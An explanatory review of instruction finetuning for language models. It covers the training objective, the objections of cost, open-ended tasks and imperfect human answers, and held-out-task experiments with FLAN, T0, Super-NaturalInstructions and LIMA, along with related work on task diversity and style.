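# Instruction finetuning of language models across many tasks: generalisation, data cost and the limits of imitating reference answers

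## What instruction finetuning is and the three limits raised against it

Instruction finetuning, also called instruction tuning, trains a language model to follow written instructions. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and continue training it on pairs of instructions and outputs from many tasks, such as translating, summarising, answering questions and sorting reviews into good and bad. They want a model that follows instructions in general, including instructions for tasks that aren't in the training pairs. Instruction finetuning is the many-task form of supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to raise the probability of given target outputs.

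In current practice, instruction finetuning is one of several training stages. The University of Mannheim's *Post-Training and Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes it and two kinds of reinforcement learning as complementary stages that developers can mix. The RLHF Book's *Overview* still counts supervised finetuning (SFT) as a necessary foundation for the best performance. The objections to instruction finetuning matter partly because they are the usual reason for adding the other stages.

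### Why a base model does not simply answer

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, over an enormous amount of text. A base model that receives a request therefore produces whatever would plausibly follow that request in a document, which is often not an answer. Teaching slides from the University of Toronto give the example of a person asking for a big favour, where a likely next line on the internet is that the other person is too busy today.

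*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. One prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Another asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model wrote "The small dog crossed the road." Both are decent continuations, since the first could be the next line of a worksheet and the second finishes a sentence. The failures show only that the prompts did not set the task, and the model may still have known the physics and the French.

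Users worked around this by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the answer. For example, GPT-2 would summarise a news article if the prompt ended with "TL;DR:" ("too long, didn't read"), according to Sharma's *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF*, slides for a Stanford course in spring 2024. Another way is to put a few solved examples into the prompt. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, noted that GPT-3 did much worse on reading comprehension and question answering without such examples. They suggested one potential reason, that a request without examples looks too little like the pretraining text.

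Instruction finetuning trains a model to answer a request given on its own. For the moon-landing prompt, a person writes a short story about a giant rocket ship and astronauts who bring home moon rocks, and training raises the probability of that story after that prompt. After many such pairs on many subjects, an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. Stanford's *Post-Training, RLHF, and DPO*, notes on a guest lecture by Sharma, describes finetuning as turning the broad competence gained in pretraining into an interface. This is a useful first picture, but how much more the model learns from the finetuning examples is an open question for experiment.

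### From a labelled example to a training pair

Much of the early training material came from datasets that researchers had labelled for other purposes. A template, which is wording with a slot for the text, turns a labelled record into an instruction and an output. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, one record holds a film review that begins "It sounds like a great plot, the actors are first grade" and the label 1, for positive. Putting the review into the template "{text} Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?" gives the instruction, and writing the label as a word gives the output, "Yes". A second template, "The following movie review expresses what sentiment? {text}", turns the same record into another pair, with the output "Positive".

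Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that for sentiment data the instruction asked for a film review and the review became the output. In yes-or-no tasks, a model may spread its probability over the many ways of saying yes, leaving little for the exact word "yes", so they appended a list of the permitted answers to the instruction. No such list is possible for the reversed task, because countless other reviews would have done as well as the stored one.

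Jurafsky and Martin stress that the training objective stays the same as in pretraining. What makes the method supervised is that each instruction comes with an output that counts as correct, the reference answer. O'Connor (2025), in *Instructions and Alignment*, writes the goal as maximising the log probability of the response given the instruction. Spelled out token by token, and with the sign reversed so that lower is better, this is the cross-entropy loss:

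L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here x is the instruction, including any text it contains, such as the review, and y_t is the token at position t in the reference answer. The model assigns that token the probability p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}), given the instruction and the earlier tokens of the reference answer. Σ is the sum over all positions t in the answer, log is the natural logarithm, and L is the loss for this one pair. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average of L over many pairs.

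Suppose the reference answer is "Yes" followed by a token that marks the end. If the model gives these two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is 0.51 + 0.11, or about 0.62. If training raises the first probability to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16. The earlier tokens y_1 … y_{t−1} in the formula come from the reference answer, so during training the model never has to continue from its own text. The formula also includes no answer other than the reference, so a different answer, good or bad, affects the loss only insofar as its probability reduces the probability of the reference.

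Jurafsky and Martin describe an older kind of finetuning that added a new output layer for a particular task and trained it with that task's loss. A sentiment classifier built this way can only classify sentiment. Instruction finetuning keeps the output as text, so one model can attempt any task that can be expressed in words. It also takes little computation compared with pretraining. Wei and colleagues needed about 60 hours on 128 processor cores to finetune a model with 137 billion parameters.

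The method grew out of multi-task training. Google's T5 (2020) treated every task as text in and text out, so one model could train on all of them together with a single loss. In 2021 several groups added a description of each task in plain language. Natural Instructions reused the guidelines that dataset makers had written for their paid annotators. Wei and colleagues' FLAN model used short templates of the kind shown above, and T0 drew on PromptSource, a public collection of prompts. The descriptions varied widely in length. In a table that O'Connor reproduces, Natural Instructions had 61 tasks with definitions of 134 words on average, PromptSource had 176 tasks with about 25 words each, and FLAN had 62 tasks with about 8.

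### Preference data, RLHF and verifiable rewards

The main alternatives to imitating a reference answer all rely on judging outputs. Preference data record which of two or more outputs, usually from a model, a judge found better. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the judge needs an opinion about the result but doesn't need to know how to produce it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, r(x, y), which gives a number to an output y for an instruction x. The usual assumption is that a judge prefers output a to output b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model then writes its own outputs, and training adjusts it to raise

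E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. In the second, π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model before this stage (normally after instruction finetuning), KL measures how far the two have diverged, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences, so a model trained to maximise the reward alone can end up with outputs that score well but read badly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler, related method that fits the language model directly to the preference data, without a separate reward model.

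Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a program passes a test. Sharma (2026), in *The Post-Training Frontier*, says that this training led to the reasoning models, but that not everything can be made verifiable. Both this method and RLHF use external judgements of text the model generates, whereas instruction finetuning requires the text itself to come from outside the model.

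### The objections as Stanford teaches them

CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing, gives a short list of limits to instruction finetuning. The first, which Sharma calls obvious in the 2024 slides, is that ground-truth data for tasks are expensive to collect. Wei and colleagues used existing datasets because building a many-task collection from scratch would have taken too many resources. Yang (2026), in *Post-training*, the slides for the winter 2026 edition of CS224N, says that RLHF gets further than instruction finetuning but is also expensive in data. The objection must therefore be that writing answers costs more than judging them, for the same improvement.

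Another limit is that open-ended tasks have no right answer. The course's example is a request for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. The loss treats the story in the dataset as the target and gives no credit for a better one. This objection doesn't apply to the film review, where the answer is "Yes", so its weight depends on what people ask for. OpenAI sorted customers' prompts by type for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model of 2022, and O'Connor's slides include the result. Most of the prompts were open-ended. About 46 per cent asked the model to generate text and another 11 per cent to brainstorm, compared with 3.5 per cent for classification.

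The course's other complaint is that the loss penalises all token errors equally, although some are worse than others. In the slides, the reference sentence is "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" is a small slip, while "musical" is wrong. The penalty does vary with the probability the model gives the reference token, but not with how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. If the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.3, the loss at that position is about 1.2, whether the remaining 0.7 went to "adventure" or to "musical". O'Connor makes the related complaint that SFT offers no way to mark a continuation as one that people do not want.

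Sharma's 2024 slides then add that "humans generate suboptimal answers". They state this without qualification and give no example or figure. The point seems to have been new that year. Yang's *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of slides for another Stanford course, credits the 2023 edition of CS224N and lists only the cost, the missing right answer and the equal penalties. Yang's 2026 slides also omit the point, while Sharma's 2026 slides, for a course on reinforcement learning, repeat it in the same words. The written notes on Sharma's guest lecture say only that human demonstrations *can* be suboptimal.

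The difference in wording matters because one claim is much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that some human answers fall short of the best possible answer, which is hard to deny but isn't by itself a reason to stop imitating people. The stronger claim is that the answers people write for training are commonly worse than answers the model could already produce and a judge would choose. If that is true, imitation moves the model towards the worse answers, and people's time is better spent judging answers than writing them. The slides assert something like this without arguing for it, so the supporting argument has to come from other sources.

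The three limits are therefore cost, the lack of a single right answer and the quality of human answers. The equal penalties make the last two worse, because the model is penalised as much for a good alternative to the reference as for nonsense, and is trained to reproduce the reference's mistakes as strongly as its sound parts. According to the course, all three limits lead to the general complaint that raising the probability of stored answers is a different objective from satisfying the people who ask.

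Different kinds of evidence bear on each limit. Accounts of cost and experiments on how few examples are enough address the first. Theory and measurements of output variety address the second. Judged comparisons of human and model answers address the third, but only controlled comparisons, in which the same starting model is trained once by imitation and once from rewards, can show whether the gap between those answers matters for the finished model. Experiments on unseen tasks test how well the method works at all, apart from these limits.

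## Experiments on unseen tasks: number of tasks, examples per task and model size

Researchers can test whether instruction finetuning carries over to new tasks by leaving some tasks out of the finetuning data and trying the finished model on them. They ran many such experiments between 2021 and 2024. Repeating the experiments with fewer tasks, fewer examples or smaller models also showed a good deal about what the training data has to contain.

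### Keeping whole types of task out of training

Removing a single dataset makes the test too easy. A model that was not trained on IMDB film reviews may still have been trained on Yelp customer reviews, and classifying either as good or bad is a similar task. Wei and colleagues therefore grouped their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They called a dataset unseen only if the finetuning data contained nothing from any cluster it belonged to. For each cluster they tested, they finetuned a separate model on the other clusters, leaving out closely related tasks. For example, the model they tested on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was not finetuned on paraphrase detection either.

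In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used the same basic design for T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. They held out four types of task: natural language inference, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), word sense disambiguation and sentence completion. They chose inference because most people find it intuitive without ever being trained in it.

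*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) merged eight earlier collections into 1,991 tasks. It tested the model on types of task missing from training, on new datasets of a familiar type, and on new examples of tasks the model had trained on. Only the first two tests measure performance on unseen tasks.

These results depend on how researchers sort the datasets, which is partly a matter of judgement. Sanh and colleagues call the categories "fuzzy" and note that datasets filed under common sense range from grade-school science to US cultural norms. They grouped datasets more by task format than by the skill required. A held-out task can therefore have a new format but require a skill, such as seeing what a passage implies, that the model was trained on extensively.

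### What FLAN and T0 gained

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both worked zero-shot (without solved examples in the prompt). The count slightly overstates FLAN's advantage, because it uses the instruction wording that did best on a separate development set for each dataset. GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finetuning.

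Comparing FLAN with its own base model, LaMDA-PT, comes closer to that, and the results vary a lot by task. In French-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 zero-shot on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations that runs from 0 to 100. FLAN scored 35.5 on average over several wordings, although its finetuning had included no translation. LaMDA-PT scored 34.7 when its prompt contained a few solved examples, so it could already translate, and finetuning on other tasks mostly removed the need to show it what the user wanted.

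On the first part of ANLI, a hard set of inference questions, by contrast, LaMDA-PT got 39.6 per cent right without solved examples in the prompt and 39.0 per cent with them, while FLAN averaged 47.7 per cent. Finetuning improved accuracy here even though adding examples to the prompt did not.

Instruction finetuning helped least on tasks that already resembled pretraining. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on seven commonsense and coreference tasks written as an unfinished sentence or paragraph, and it beat its base model on only three. Finetuning raised the score from 79.5 to 92.2 per cent on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, but lowered it from 57.0 to 56.4 per cent on HellaSwag, another completion task. Wei and colleagues attribute the weak results to instructions being largely redundant when the task is to continue the text.

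T0 seems to contradict this, since it improved on its base model on all 11 held-out datasets, including the sentence completions. However, Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that GPT-3's developers had written for a base model, whereas Sanh and colleagues gave T0 and its base model identical prompts, many of them phrased as instructions. Base models handle instructions badly, so part of T0's gain may come from its base model's poor performance on those prompts. T0 also matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. That result is harder to dismiss, because Sanh and colleagues reported the median over all their prompts rather than selecting among them.

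Wei and colleagues tested whether instructions add anything beyond practice on many tasks by finetuning on the same tasks without instructions. One version had only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." Another added a label naming the task and dataset before each input. On four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, the version without any template 37.3 and the labelled version 46.6. The two comparison models were at a disadvantage because they were tested with instructions but had not been finetuned on them, so Wei and colleagues also tested the labelled version with labels. It scored 47.0, eight points below FLAN. The labelled version scored higher than FLAN on inference, but largely because of one dataset with only 56 test examples.

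### Overlap with the pretraining text

LaMDA-PT was pretrained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, which surely included some test questions. Wei and colleagues removed test examples that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text and scored FLAN again on the clean examples that remained. Some datasets had almost none left, such as DROP, a reading comprehension test, where only 61 of 9,536 questions were clean. Most of the overlap, however, was in the passages rather than the questions and answers. Across the datasets, they found no tendency for FLAN to do worse on the clean examples. Its scores did fall by more than one per cent on ReCoRD and PIQA, two completion tasks where a memorised sentence could well give away the answer.

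This kind of check finds copies of test questions but not other examples of the same task. Sanh and colleagues suspect that such examples in the pretraining data explain a large part of what base models can do zero-shot. They mention the many websites that list trivia questions with their answers, which can serve as training data for question answering. An "unseen" task in these experiments is therefore one left out of finetuning, though the model may have seen examples of it in pretraining.

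This is less of a problem for judging finetuning, because FLAN and LaMDA-PT were pretrained on the same text and any help from it was available to both. However, the design can't establish that a model learned a held-out task from the other tasks. Finetuning may only have made an existing ability easier to use, as the translation scores suggest.

### Super-NaturalInstructions and scoring by overlap

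*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger test. Its 88 contributors wrote up 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, each with a definition of about 57 words and a few solved examples. For the English test, Wang and colleagues set aside 119 tasks of 12 types. They then removed any training task that came from the same source as a test task, which left 757 for training. They finetuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on these 757 tasks to produce their model, Tk-Instruct.

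They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has c words, the precision P is c divided by the length of the answer and the recall R is c divided by the length of the reference. The score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

usually multiplied by 100. Suppose the reference is "The drug is safe for children". The answer "The drug is not safe for children" shares six words in order, so R is 1, P is 6/7 and the score is 92. The answer "Children can take it" shares one word and scores 20. ROUGE-L thus rewards the wrong answer and punishes the right one. On one-word labels this problem disappears, because the score is simply 100 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one.

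| Method | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 |
| Copying the output of a solved example | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, base model | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, base model | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5, 11 billion, trained directly on the test tasks | 74.3 |

The bottom row gives an estimated ceiling, the score of a model trained on 1,000 examples of each test task. Tk-Instruct closed about 72 per cent of the gap between the T5 base model and that ceiling without training on any of the test tasks, which is strong evidence of transfer. Its ten-point lead over InstructGPT is less meaningful, because Tk-Instruct was trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the format of the test, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT with RLHF for its customers' requests. On those requests,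 judges preferred InstructGPT to models finetuned on FLAN or T0 data.

T0's score shows that format matters. T0 also started from an 11-billion-parameter T5 and had trained on dozens of datasets, yet it scored only two points above the base model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their style of instruction was too different from T0's prompts. Their own experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model support this. A model trained only on definitions scored 45.0 when the test prompt held a definition, but 36.4 when it held two solved examples. A model trained only on two solved examples scored 49.3 in its own format and 22.4 when it had to work from a definition. A model trained on both scored 54.3, and did nearly as well as the single-format models when either part was missing. A model that transfers to new tasks may therefore still do poorly when users phrase their instructions differently from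 its training data.

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with the references. The workers rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference in 77 per cent of cases. Across several methods, such ratings correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998, so the metric works well for ranking systems even though it is unreliable for single answers. Wang and colleagues report that it fails on rewriting and error correction, where a model can score highly by copying the input.

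They also acknowledge that their tasks lean towards short outputs. In the non-English test, copying the output of a solved example scored 50.3, almost as much as GPT-3's 51.3. T0 often didn't have to write anything, because for multiple-choice tasks Sanh and colleagues took the listed option with the highest probability under the model. These tests therefore mainly show transfer to tasks with a short right answer. They have little bearing on requests for stories, advice or ideas, where the lack of a right answer and the quality of human answers become serious objections.

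### More tasks and larger models

Finetuning on more tasks improves performance on unseen ones. Wei and colleagues finetuned on one to seven clusters of tasks and tested on three others. Average performance on those three rose with every cluster added except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. Because adding a cluster also adds datasets, they ran a separate experiment that kept all seven clusters and increased the datasets in each from one to as many as four. This improved the average by almost 10 per cent, so adding more tasks of the same types also helps.

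Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 757 tasks and found that performance grew log-linearly with the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The first hundred tasks therefore improved performance far more than the last hundred. Performance also grew log-linearly with model size. T5-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 48.4 after training on 128. In this range, about six times as many tasks made up for a model about a quarter of the size. Adding tasks is the better choice when collecting them costs less than running a larger model, but the cost rises steadily because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of tasks again.

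In the earlier FLAN experiments, finetuning raised performance on held-out tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it for models of 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks. This does not hold for small models in general, since the finetuned T5-large scored 48.0 and the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored only 30.2. The experiments differed in architecture, prompts and number of tasks, so comparing them can't explain why the small FLAN models got worse. But the T5-large result shows that the method can work on models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

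In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) extended the count to 1,836 tasks and found a similar capacity problem, but on tasks included in the finetuning. They finetuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of the tasks, always including the same eight to track performance on them. Performance on those eight peaked at around 200 tasks in total and then declined, though the decline started later and was less steep for larger models. They tested unseen tasks with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. MMLU scores kept rising log-linearly with the number of tasks, up to the full 1,836, for every model size except the smallest. Even T5-Base, which is smaller than any model in the FLAN test, kept improving.

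So a developer who cares about a few known tasks should stop adding others much sooner than one who wants a general model. A larger model may avoid this conflict. When Iyer and colleagues increased the number of training tasks for a 30-billion-parameter model from 16 to 1,024, scores on unseen tasks improved and scores on the trained tasks did not change. When they added whole categories of tasks, zero-shot scores on unseen tasks rose, but scores with solved examples in the prompt were mixed and tended to fall. They note that their first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so even the smallest run in this experiment had plenty of variety.

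### Examples per task

Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples per task and found that performance on unseen tasks stopped improving at 64. For 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 training pairs, whereas the full collection has over 3,000 examples per task on average. They warn that using more examples lengthens training and risks overfitting to the training tasks.

Iyer and colleagues capped how heavily a large dataset could weigh in the training mixture. Caps anywhere between 128 and 4,096 examples gave about the same results, and every cap beat having none. This differs somewhat from varying how many examples exist, since a cap changes how often the model trains on a dataset, but it also suggests that large datasets contribute little beyond a modest share.

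If 64 answers per task are enough, the objection about cost applies less to writing answers than to finding new tasks worth writing them for. LIMA, a 2023 model finetuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, is a more extreme example of how few answers can be enough. However, the figure of 64 comes from a 3-billion-parameter model and mostly short outputs, and it describes transfer to other tasks. The score of 74.3 for direct training suggests that getting the best result on one particular task may still take thousands of examples.

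Reversing a dataset's inputs and outputs can create a new task without new data. In one of FLAN's reversed templates, for example, the model writes a review to fit a given rating. When Longpre and colleagues retrained a 3-billion-parameter T5 without such reversals, its zero-shot MMLU score dropped from 50.3 to 41.7, while its scores on trained tasks hardly changed.

Rewording the instruction takes even less work, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference. Sanh and colleagues found that more prompts per dataset raised T0's median score on held-out tasks and made it less sensitive to wording. T0's prompts may have varied more, since they came from 36 contributors whom the researchers had encouraged to be creative.

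### Counting tasks against measuring variety

The number of tasks in a collection is a poor measure of its value. When Longpre and colleagues finetuned the same T5 on different collections, it scored 41.4 on zero-shot MMLU with FLAN's 62 datasets and 35.6 with Super-NaturalInstructions, which has over 1,500 tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions also supplies most of the tasks in their combined collection, yet leaving it out of an equally weighted mixture lowered performance by only half a point. Leaving out the tasks from T0's collection that FLAN lacked lowered it by 2.6 points. They conclude that a model can be trained on too many tasks from one source, and caution that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not help without attention to variety and quality.

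Real collections differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what variety contributes. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) replaced natural language with a task they could control completely. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, which the model must apply to the first match in a sequence. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples and varied only the number of different rules those examples covered, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

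Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always learned to apply a new one, while models trained on fewer than 300 never did, even with thousands of examples per rule. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules. Apparently, learning the individual rules is enough below that number, and learning the replacement operation itself becomes worthwhile above it. Spreading the examples unevenly across rules made models trained on 1,000 rules worse, because the rare rules contributed little, but it made little difference with 10,000.

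In another test they restricted the rules to strings with a repetitive structure, such as "aaabbbccc" or "abcabc". Models trained on a single structure scored zero on less restricted strings, however many rules they were trained on. Mixing two of the structures didn't help, but mixing three did. Many similar tasks can thus be worth less than fewer, more varied ones, which may be what happened with Super-NaturalInstructions on MMLU.

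These models had no pretraining, whereas a base model has already been exposed to a huge variety of tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they did test one pretrained model. They finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to replace a word and then encrypt the replacement. With few distinct instructions, it was correct only when there was nothing to replace. Their follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), finetuned another pretrained model, Mistral 7B, on 50,000 examples of applying algebraic rules. Covering more rules with the same number of examples again improved accuracy on new rules. The direction of the effect therefore holds after pretraining, but the thresholds of 300 and 1,000 are specific to the toy task and shouldn't be used to design a real dataset.

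Theorists have since tried to define variety. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) observes that researchers use the word for both the number of tasks of one kind and the number of kinds. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) adds a measure of how far apart the tasks lie. In its experiment, each task is a simple linear function that the model has to infer from examples in the prompt. The researchers represent each function as a point on a sphere. When the training tasks came from a small cap of the sphere, the model learned a solution that worked only for nearby tasks. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, the model also handled tasks on the opposite side. This isn't instruction finetuning, and nobody knows how to represent tasks such as summarising and translating as points on a sphere, but it gives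 a reason why the number of tasks alone predicts so little.

### Tests on newer models

There is less evidence for current models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) finetuned Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on worked solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to find. The training sets covered 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the available challenges, with three solutions for each. On one benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4 per cent before finetuning, 58.2 per cent after training on a tenth of the challenges and 73.6 per cent after training on all of them. The full set also contained ten times as much data as the smallest, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone, and every challenge came from a single field.

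*Forge* (2026) did hold the amount of data roughly constant. It trained on hard optimisation problems and tested on other material, such as mathematics and instruction following. Training on ten kinds of problem gave an average test score of 53.6, compared with 53.0 for three kinds with 3.3 times as much data each. The paper calls this finding striking, but 0.6 points is a small difference on which to base a claim about variety. The training also used reinforcement learning rather than imitation of reference answers, and the two may transfer differently.

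Neither study repeats the FLAN design of holding out whole types of task from a broad collection. That design is harder to apply to current base models because they are trained on more text, which makes it harder to identify a type of task that their training data didn't include. Both results agree with the earlier work, but the strong evidence that task variety determines transfer to unseen tasks still comes from models released before 2025.

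## Experiments on what the examples teach: style, knowledge and skill

FLAN's results on translation and natural language inference left it unclear whether finetuning only makes existing abilities easier to use or also teaches new ones. Starting in 2023, researchers tested directly what a model learns from its training pairs. Some removed as much of the training as they could and checked whether the model still followed instructions. Others added examples, or facts missing from the pretraining text, and checked whether the model learned them.

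### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) finetuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs. They took 400 highly rated answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 pairs themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant. They used no preference data or RLHF.

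Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43 per cent of prompts, Claude's on 46 per cent, Bard's on 58 per cent and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65 per cent. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57 per cent of prompts. All four models also had different pretraining from LIMA. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because it had the same base model as LIMA and was finetuned on 52,000 automatically generated pairs. The workers tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca too.

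Zhou and colleagues drew the superficial alignment hypothesis from these results. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training.

Further experiments supported the idea. LIMA, which was trained without any conversations, failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to its training data, it failed on 1 of 46. They also finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using sixteen times as much data did not improve the grade, but filtering the answers for quality and style raised it by half a point.

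As finetuning went on, LIMA gave lower probability to Stack Exchange answers outside its training set, which is normally a sign of too much training. Yet ChatGPT rated LIMA's own answers more highly than before. The loss, which finetuning minimises, was such a poor guide to answer quality that the researchers chose the final version by hand.

The hypothesis makes two claims, one about where abilities come from and one about how many examples are enough. LIMA's results bear mostly on the second, and only where people or ChatGPT judged answers by reading them. The test prompts may also have favoured LIMA somewhat. One group of the researchers wrote the training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the groups.

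### Following instructions with less training

If finetuning mainly selects a style, a finetuned model should agree with its base model except on the words that carry the style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 instructions. At each position, they gave the base model the instruction and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models differed most near the start of an answer. Two other pairs of models, finetuned with SFT but no RLHF, gave similar results.

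These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the base model always received the chat model's text up to the token being predicted, and a single token can decide the rest of an answer. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with chess. A weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, but working out which of the weak engine's moves to change, and how, could still be very hard.

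Lin and colleagues therefore tried to get good answers from base models without finetuning. Their method, URIAL, adds about 1,000 tokens before every instruction, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three solved examples. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety. With URIAL, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47. On two stronger base models, URIAL beat the developers' finetuned versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and by 4.74 to 4.67 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

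Style accounts for much of this. The smaller Llama 2 scored only 3.18 when given solved examples in a plain style and no description of an assistant. URIAL's examples, which have a friendly opening, numbered points and a closing summary, raised even the factuality score, from 3.56 to 4.16, although the same three examples came before every question. The scores don't show whether the style made the model's answers more accurate or GPT-4 gave credit for the style. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need finetuning.

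Hewitt and colleagues deleted the instructions from LIMA's pairs and finetuned on the answers alone, so training raised p(y), the probability of an answer y, but never p(y | x), its probability given the instruction x. A judge model compared the result with a model finetuned on the full pairs, with a correction for length. Llama 2 7B finetuned on answers alone won 43.3 per cent of these comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4 per cent.

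They explain this by the base model's existing ability to match answers to instructions. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer to a different instruction in 80.4 per cent of cases, compared with 77.4 per cent for the instruction-finetuned model. The base model may have given any answer less probability than other text, such as another question, and training on answers alone would correct that.

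Hewitt and colleagues then finetuned models on just one kind of task and tested them on general requests.

| Finetuning data | Llama 2 7B: wins against the instruction-finetuned model | OLMo 7B: wins against the instruction-finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
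| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model finetuned only on poems would write a biography when asked for one. The exception was the model finetuned on chess games, which answered nearly every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is because chess games begin in so few ways. By 2024 it was becoming common for developers to put instruction data into pretraining text, so the models might only have been repeating something they had learned in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo to check this, because its developers had not deliberately added such data.

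In their last experiment they did no training. They wrote three rules that give every token w a score, turned the scores into probabilities p_rules, and multiplied these by the base model's:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. One rule slowly raises the probability of stopping, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4 per cent of comparisons. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10 and 16 per cent.

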